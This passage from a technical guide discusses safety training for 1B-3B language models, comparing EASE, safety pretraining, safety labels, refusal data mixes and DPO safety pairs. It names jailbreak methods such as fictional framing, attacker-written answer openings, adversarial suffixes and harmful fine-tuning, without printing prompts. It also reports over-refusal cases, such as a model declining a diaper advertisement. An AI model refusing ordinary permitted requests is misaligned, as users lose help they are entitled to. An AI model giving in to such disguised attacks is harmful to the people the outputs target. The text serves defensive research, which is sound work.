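| Failure | How it shows in the results |
|---|---|
| The model refuses too broadly | Refusal and over-refusal rise together, and reading the answers reveals stock refusals to harmless prompts |
| The chat template or tokenizer is wrong | General skills and refusals are both poor at one size, in every version |
| The learning rate is unsuitable | The best rate is at the edge of the search, or the effect changes sharply at a neighbouring rate |
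| Confused answers count as safe | Few answers are harmful even without safety data, but few are clear refusals |
| The judge is worse on small models | The two judges agree at 7B and disagree at 1B |
| The test is too easy | Both sizes score near 100%, and the half share does as well as the full mix |
| The "no safety data" version contains refusals | It refuses many harmful prompts in clear, fluent language |
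| Training prompts overlap with the test | Scores are high on familiar tests and much lower on the unseen one |
| The result depends on the seed | Runs of one version differ as much as the versions do |

A model that refuses too broadly can still score well on harmful prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to refuse harmful political requests. The model's average rate of unsafe answers fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

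Experienced teams can miss tokenizer errors. After releasing the OLMo 2 instruct models, Walsh and colleagues noticed that the instruct tokenizer split text differently from the one used in pretraining. They retrained the models and relabelled the originals as previews.

A faulty test can also make it look as if the data doesn't carry over. In Djuhera and colleagues' results, the Tulu 3 data raised the HumanEval coding score by 23.8 points at 8B but by only 1.2 points at 1.7B, probably because of a problem with the test setup at 1.7B.

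## Changing the safety training for a small model

If the reused mixture works badly for a 1B model, the developer's next step depends on which prompts the model gets wrong. A model that writes scam messages needs different changes from one that refuses to write warnings about scams.

| Symptom | Change to try | Tests at 1B to 3B |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses direct requests but answers disguised ones | Teach it to reason about safety before answering | Three models |
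| Refusals disappear when someone fine-tunes the model on harmless data | Put safety data into pretraining | Two projects at 1.7B |
| The model answers direct harmful requests | Raise the share of safety data in SFT | One 1.7B model |
| The model refuses harmless requests | Add general data or harmless lookalikes | One 1.7B model |
| Refusals fade during DPO | Add safety pairs to the preference data | Three failed attempts in one 1.7B project |

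### Reasoning about disguised requests

A small model can refuse a direct request for scam text and still write the same text when the request says it is for a character in a novel. *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the model to reason in writing about disguised requests before answering. The training started from the released instruct versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which already refuse most direct requests.

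#### Choosing a teacher

Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B to reason by copying the output of larger models, called teachers, and tested each version on 250 disguised prompts. Reasoning models were better teachers than ordinary instruct models. A 14B reasoning model was the best teacher, ahead of a 32B one and the full DeepSeek R1, perhaps because a small model can't follow the reasoning of a much stronger one. A 7B teacher was too weak. It sometimes gave harmful answers, and the small model did worse even after a filter had removed them.

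With one student and 250 prompts, the exact ranking of the teachers could be partly due to chance. The result is still a good reason not to pick the largest teacher by default.

#### Copying the reasoning

Shi and colleagues took 10,000 harmful prompts from an existing dataset and had a language model sort them by type of harm. They gave a teacher model each prompt with a written policy for its type of harm, and the teacher wrote its reasoning and a final answer. They used Llama Guard 3 8B to filter out harmful answers.

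The student's training data included the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, but not the policy. The student had to learn the policy's content from examples, for instance that a scam text written for a novel works just as well in real life.

#### Limiting it to disguised prompts

After this training, the model reasoned about nearly everything, including harmless questions. That would make a phone app slow, so a second round of SFT taught it when to skip the reasoning. The data had three parts:

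- 1,500 disguised harmful prompts with the teacher's reasoning. Shi and colleagues ran the original instruct model on 10,000 such prompts from WildJailbreak's training set and picked from those that drew a harmful answer.
- 1,000 direct harmful prompts with immediate refusals.
- 1,750 ordinary prompts with immediate answers.

The finished models reasoned about roughly 80% of the disguised prompts in WildJailbreak's test set, fewer than 5% of direct harmful requests, and none of the questions in three tests of general skill. Choosing reasoning data for prompts that the model had failed on gave an attack success rate of 6.9% on WildJailbreak, compared with 10.2% for choosing it at random.

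#### What the 17% and 90% mean

Shi and colleagues compared EASE with two other kinds of training. Refusal training used the same harmful prompts and final answers but left out the reasoning. Deliberative alignment, an earlier method, teaches the model to reason about safety on every prompt. The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak's 2,000 disguised harmful prompts.

| Model | As released | Refusal training | Deliberative alignment | EASE |
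|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 3.4% |

The paper claims that EASE reduces jailbreak success by "up to 17%" compared with refusal training. That figure is in percentage points and matches Llama's result on harmful prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, where the success rate fell from 26.1% to 8.4%, a relative reduction of about two thirds.

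EASE reduces inference overhead by up to 90% compared with deliberative alignment, but it doesn't make the released model faster. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Qwen2.5 1.5B generated 317 tokens per answer after deliberative alignment, 31 after EASE, and 29 as released. EASE also makes some refusals slower. On WildJailbreak, Llama generated 61 tokens per answer after refusal training and 333 after EASE.

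EASE's lead over deliberative alignment is smaller on prompts that are less like its training data. On Do-Anything-Now, EASE had a slightly higher attack success rate than deliberative alignment for Qwen2.5 1.5B (3.5% against 2.2%) and a slightly lower rate for the two 3B models. Most of the benefit on unfamiliar jailbreaks therefore seems to come from the reasoning itself.

#### The missing over-refusal test

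Llama Guard filtered the training answers, identified the prompts the model had failed on, and scored the final tests. If it misses some kind of harmful answer, the prompts that produce such answers are left out of the training data and also count as successes in the results, which a second judge would catch.

A bigger problem is that Shi and colleagues did not test over-refusal. The reasoning examples all came from harmful prompts, so a model could learn that reasoning always ends in a refusal. If a user asked for a scene in which the grandmother sees through the trick and hangs up, the model might notice that the request is for a novel, start to reason, and refuse. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) reports that the released 1.5B EASE model refused every harmful prompt in its evaluation set. This confirms strong refusals, but a model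 that refuses too much would get the same result.

Reasoning can lower over-refusal, as the safety reflections in *Think Before Refusal* did, though the drop was smaller in smaller models. The training data included only 200 harmful prompts. A developer who uses EASE could try to limit over-refusal by adding harmless disguised prompts from WildJailbreak to the training data, each with reasoning that ends in a helpful answer.

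### Safety data in pretraining

Instead of adding safety at the end, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, changed the text that a model learns from in the first place. Their model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters and the same architecture as SmolLM2. They prepared its pretraining data in several steps:

1. **Scoring.** Two classifiers rated web text for harm from 0 to 5, and the higher rating counted.
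2. **Rephrasing.** Llama 3.1 8B rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 to keep the facts and explain the harm. One web page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains them to a child.
3. **Refusals.** Text with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the assistant declines and explains why.
4. **Moral education.** A model rewrote those dialogues as articles about why the behaviour is wrong.
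5. **Warning tags.** A special token appeared at random places in harmful text. When the finished model writes an answer, a matching search method drops the continuations most likely to lead to that token.

#### Results against ordinary pretraining

Maini and colleagues compared SafeLM with a 1.7B model that had ordinary pretraining. Before any post-training, harmful prompts succeeded 11% of the time on SafeLM and 44% on the ordinary model. After both models had the same SFT, which included WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, the two largest parts of the Tulu 3 safety mixture, their attack success rates were near zero.

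On direct requests, the ordinary 1.7B model needed only the SFT data to match the model with safer pretraining, which is encouraging for the developer with the 8B safety data.

The difference reappeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on school mathematics data that contained no harmful content. The paper's headline reduction, from 38.8% to 8.4%, comes from this test. The table shows how each kind of pretraining data affected the result.

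| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rephrased text | 33.6% |
| With rephrased text and refusals | 25.1% |
| With rephrased text, refusals and moral education | 20.0% |
| With all of these and warning tags | 8.4% |

Removing all harmful text made the model less robust than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful content doesn't learn how to respond to it.

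The name of one released version of SafeLM lists the rephrased text, refusals and moral education but not the tags. Someone who downloads it may therefore get a model closer to the 20.0% result than the 8.4% one.

#### Over-refusal in SafeLM

Maini and colleagues found no increase in over-refusal on 300 harmless prompts about sensitive topics, although their introduction mentions a modest effect on helpfulness. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *Beyond Safe Data*, which compared SafeLM with their own 1.7B model. That model had ordinary pretraining and SFT on part of the Tulu 3 data. SafeLM gave helpful answers to 88.7% of ordinary requests, and their model to 93.7%. SafeLM refused to write an advertisement for diapers because it wouldn't promote children's products.

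SafeLM also scored 13.1 on IFEval, compared with 27.4 for the other model. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to over-refusal, but the SFT data also differed. SafeLM learned to follow instructions mostly from UltraChat, a general chat dataset, so its pretraining may not account for the whole gap.

#### The cost with a finished base model

Pretraining changes are of little use to someone who already has a base model. The model card for locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct* lists a pretraining run of 600 billion tokens, or about 6 × 10²¹ operations at the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. A GPU that performs 400 trillion operations per second would need about 4,250 hours, roughly a hundred times as long as one SFT run at this size on the Tulu 3 data. Scoring and rewriting the text would add to that time.

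The rewritten datasets are public, so a developer could continue pretraining an existing model on a sample of them. Maini and colleagues did not test this, and the benefit could be much smaller. Starting from SafeLM instead would take less compute, but the developer would first need to check how often it refuses harmless requests.

Li and colleagues tested a method that partly works without new pretraining. They inserted a short label after about every hundred words of text, marking that passage as safe or as a particular kind of unsafe. During SFT, the model learned to label the user's prompt before answering, to label each part of its answer, and to stop after an unsafe label.

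The labels were tried in pretraining, in SFT and in both. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer under two attacks. In one, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. In the other, a program searches for text that, when added to the prompt, makes the model comply.

| Where the labels appear | First words written by the attacker | Added string, AdvBench |
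|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| SFT only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Using the labels only in SFT achieved more than four fifths of the reduction from using them in both stages, so a developer with a finished base model could get most of the benefit. The smallest models may gain less, because models with labels only in SFT became much better at recognizing harmful content as size increased from 135M to 4B.

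The labels offer little protection against retraining, which anyone who downloads an open model can do without the safeguards that a company can build into its own fine-tuning service. Without those safeguards, training on harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 79.5%, even with labels in both stages.

### The share of safety data

The obvious and easiest response to a model that answers direct scam requests is to raise the share of safety data in its training. The best evidence at this scale comes from *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, a paper on a Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. After general SFT, the model refused about 1% to 3% of harmful prompts. A short extra round of SFT on refusals, helpful answers and general data raised the refusal rate to 97.2% on 218 prompts.

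To find the right mix for this round, the researchers kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed and changed only the amount of general data. With general data at 10% of the mix, the model refused all 16 harmful test prompts but also 11 of 34 harmless ones. At 40%, it refused 15 harmful prompts and 3 harmless ones, and at 60%, it refused 15 harmful prompts and 4 harmless ones.

The researchers recommend 40% general data, but with so few prompts, anything from 30% to 60% could be equally good. The large drop in over-refusal between 10% and 40% is more convincing. At 40%, refusals still make up about half of the mix, far more than in Tulu 3. That share of refusals suits a short round of training after general SFT, but not the main SFT mix.

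More safety data may also help refusals survive later training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* tested Mistral and Qwen models and found that a larger share of safety data improved safety more after further fine-tuning than before it, but gradually reduced general skill. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found the same trade-off when it combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones.

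If later fine-tuning weakens refusals, the developer can also mix safety examples into that training. *GR-SAP* (2026) reports that 10% was enough. Where possible, it drew half of these examples from difficult prompts, which a random sample would mostly have missed. These results are not specific to 1B models, which may need a different share.

### Harmless lookalikes

General data may not be enough if the model refuses only particular kinds of harmless request. An earlier version of the Portuguese model was trained on plenty of general data but still refused some people who asked how to help a friend in crisis. The researchers increased the helpful examples from 145 to 280, partly by repeating good answers to such requests. The model then refused 4 of the 34 harmless prompts, down from 8, and 15 of the 16 harmful ones, up from 14.

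This is the most direct evidence for adding lookalikes to the training data of 1B to 3B models, but it rests on a difference of four harmless prompts. Still, the method takes little work. The developer can read the needless refusals, find what they have in common, and add or repeat helpful answers to similar requests.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless wording in the harmful training prompts, which suggests a way to choose harmless lookalike prompts. If many scam requests in the data mention a grandmother, the most useful lookalikes are probably harmless requests that also mention one.

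Training on harmless prompts that look harmful doesn't have to weaken a model's refusals of harmful ones. Training on the lookalike prompts in *FalseReject* also made small models respond more safely to harmful prompts.

### Safety pairs in the preference stage

Adding pairs in which a refusal is preferred to a harmful answer may not be enough to stop refusals from fading during DPO. In the published attempts at 1.7B, the Portuguese project tried DPO three times with different sources of pairs, and none of the attempts made the model refuse.

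The second attempt is the most informative because the model refused none of 16 new harmful prompts, even though it assigned a higher reward to the preferred answer in almost every training pair.

A model can improve on the DPO loss and still comply with requests it should refuse. The average margin, β(g⁺ − g⁻), reached 1.03 with β at 0.1. The preferred answers contributed 0.85 of that, so their log-probability had risen by an average of 8.5. If a refusal had 40 tokens and the gain were spread evenly, each token would have become only about 1.24 times as likely. A 1% chance of starting with "Sorry" would rise to 1.2%, and the model would go on complying.

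These attempts started from models that usually complied with harmful prompts. OLMo 2 1B already refuses most harmful prompts after SFT, so safety pairs would only have to preserve that behaviour, which should be easier. The developer should judge the pairs by the answers the model writes rather than by the training margin.

The right balance between safety pairs and general pairs is also unclear. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) tested several proportions and recommends leaving out the general pairs, because every mix that included them left the model easier to attack than safety pairs alone. But that comparison counted only successful attacks, not over-refusal, and the results aren't specific to small models.

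### Gains and costs

The table compares changes that have both a safety result and a general skill result. The tests differ, so only the two Llama rows are directly comparable.

| Change | Model | Harmful prompts | Over-refusal | General skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Llama 3.2 3B | Attack success down from 32.5% to 12.7% | Not measured | GSM8K down from 70.2 to 66.2 |
| EASE | Llama 3.2 3B | Attack success down from 32.5% to 3.4% | Not measured | GSM8K down from 70.2 to 69.8 |
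| Safety labels in pretraining and SFT | 1.7B, English | Attack success down from 64.2% to 7.5% | Unhelpful answers to ordinary requests down from 6.3% to 4.0% | IFEval up from 27.4 to 28.1 |
| Extra round of safety SFT | 1.7B, Portuguese | Refusals up from about 2% to 97.2% | 9.2% afterwards | IFEval down from 27.8 to 22.2 |

Refusal training lowered Llama's mathematics score by 4.0 points, while EASE lowered it by 0.4 and prevented more attacks. EASE's advantage in mathematics was smaller for the two Qwen models, which lost less than two points with refusal training. The Portuguese model's seemingly large drop on IFEval probably reflects a difference of two answers, because the scores are consistent with a test of only 36 prompts.

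Over-refusal is the least certain drawback. Li and colleagues measured it on ordinary requests, which are much easier than harmless requests that look harmful. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tests a fine-tuning method that spreads safety behaviour more widely through a model, and reports that over-refusal stayed at 4.0% for Llama 3.2 3B and rose slightly for Gemma 2 2B. Stronger safety training therefore doesn't always make a small model refuse more harmless requests, but a developer who adopts EASE would have to test it for over-refusal on harmful-looking requests themselves.
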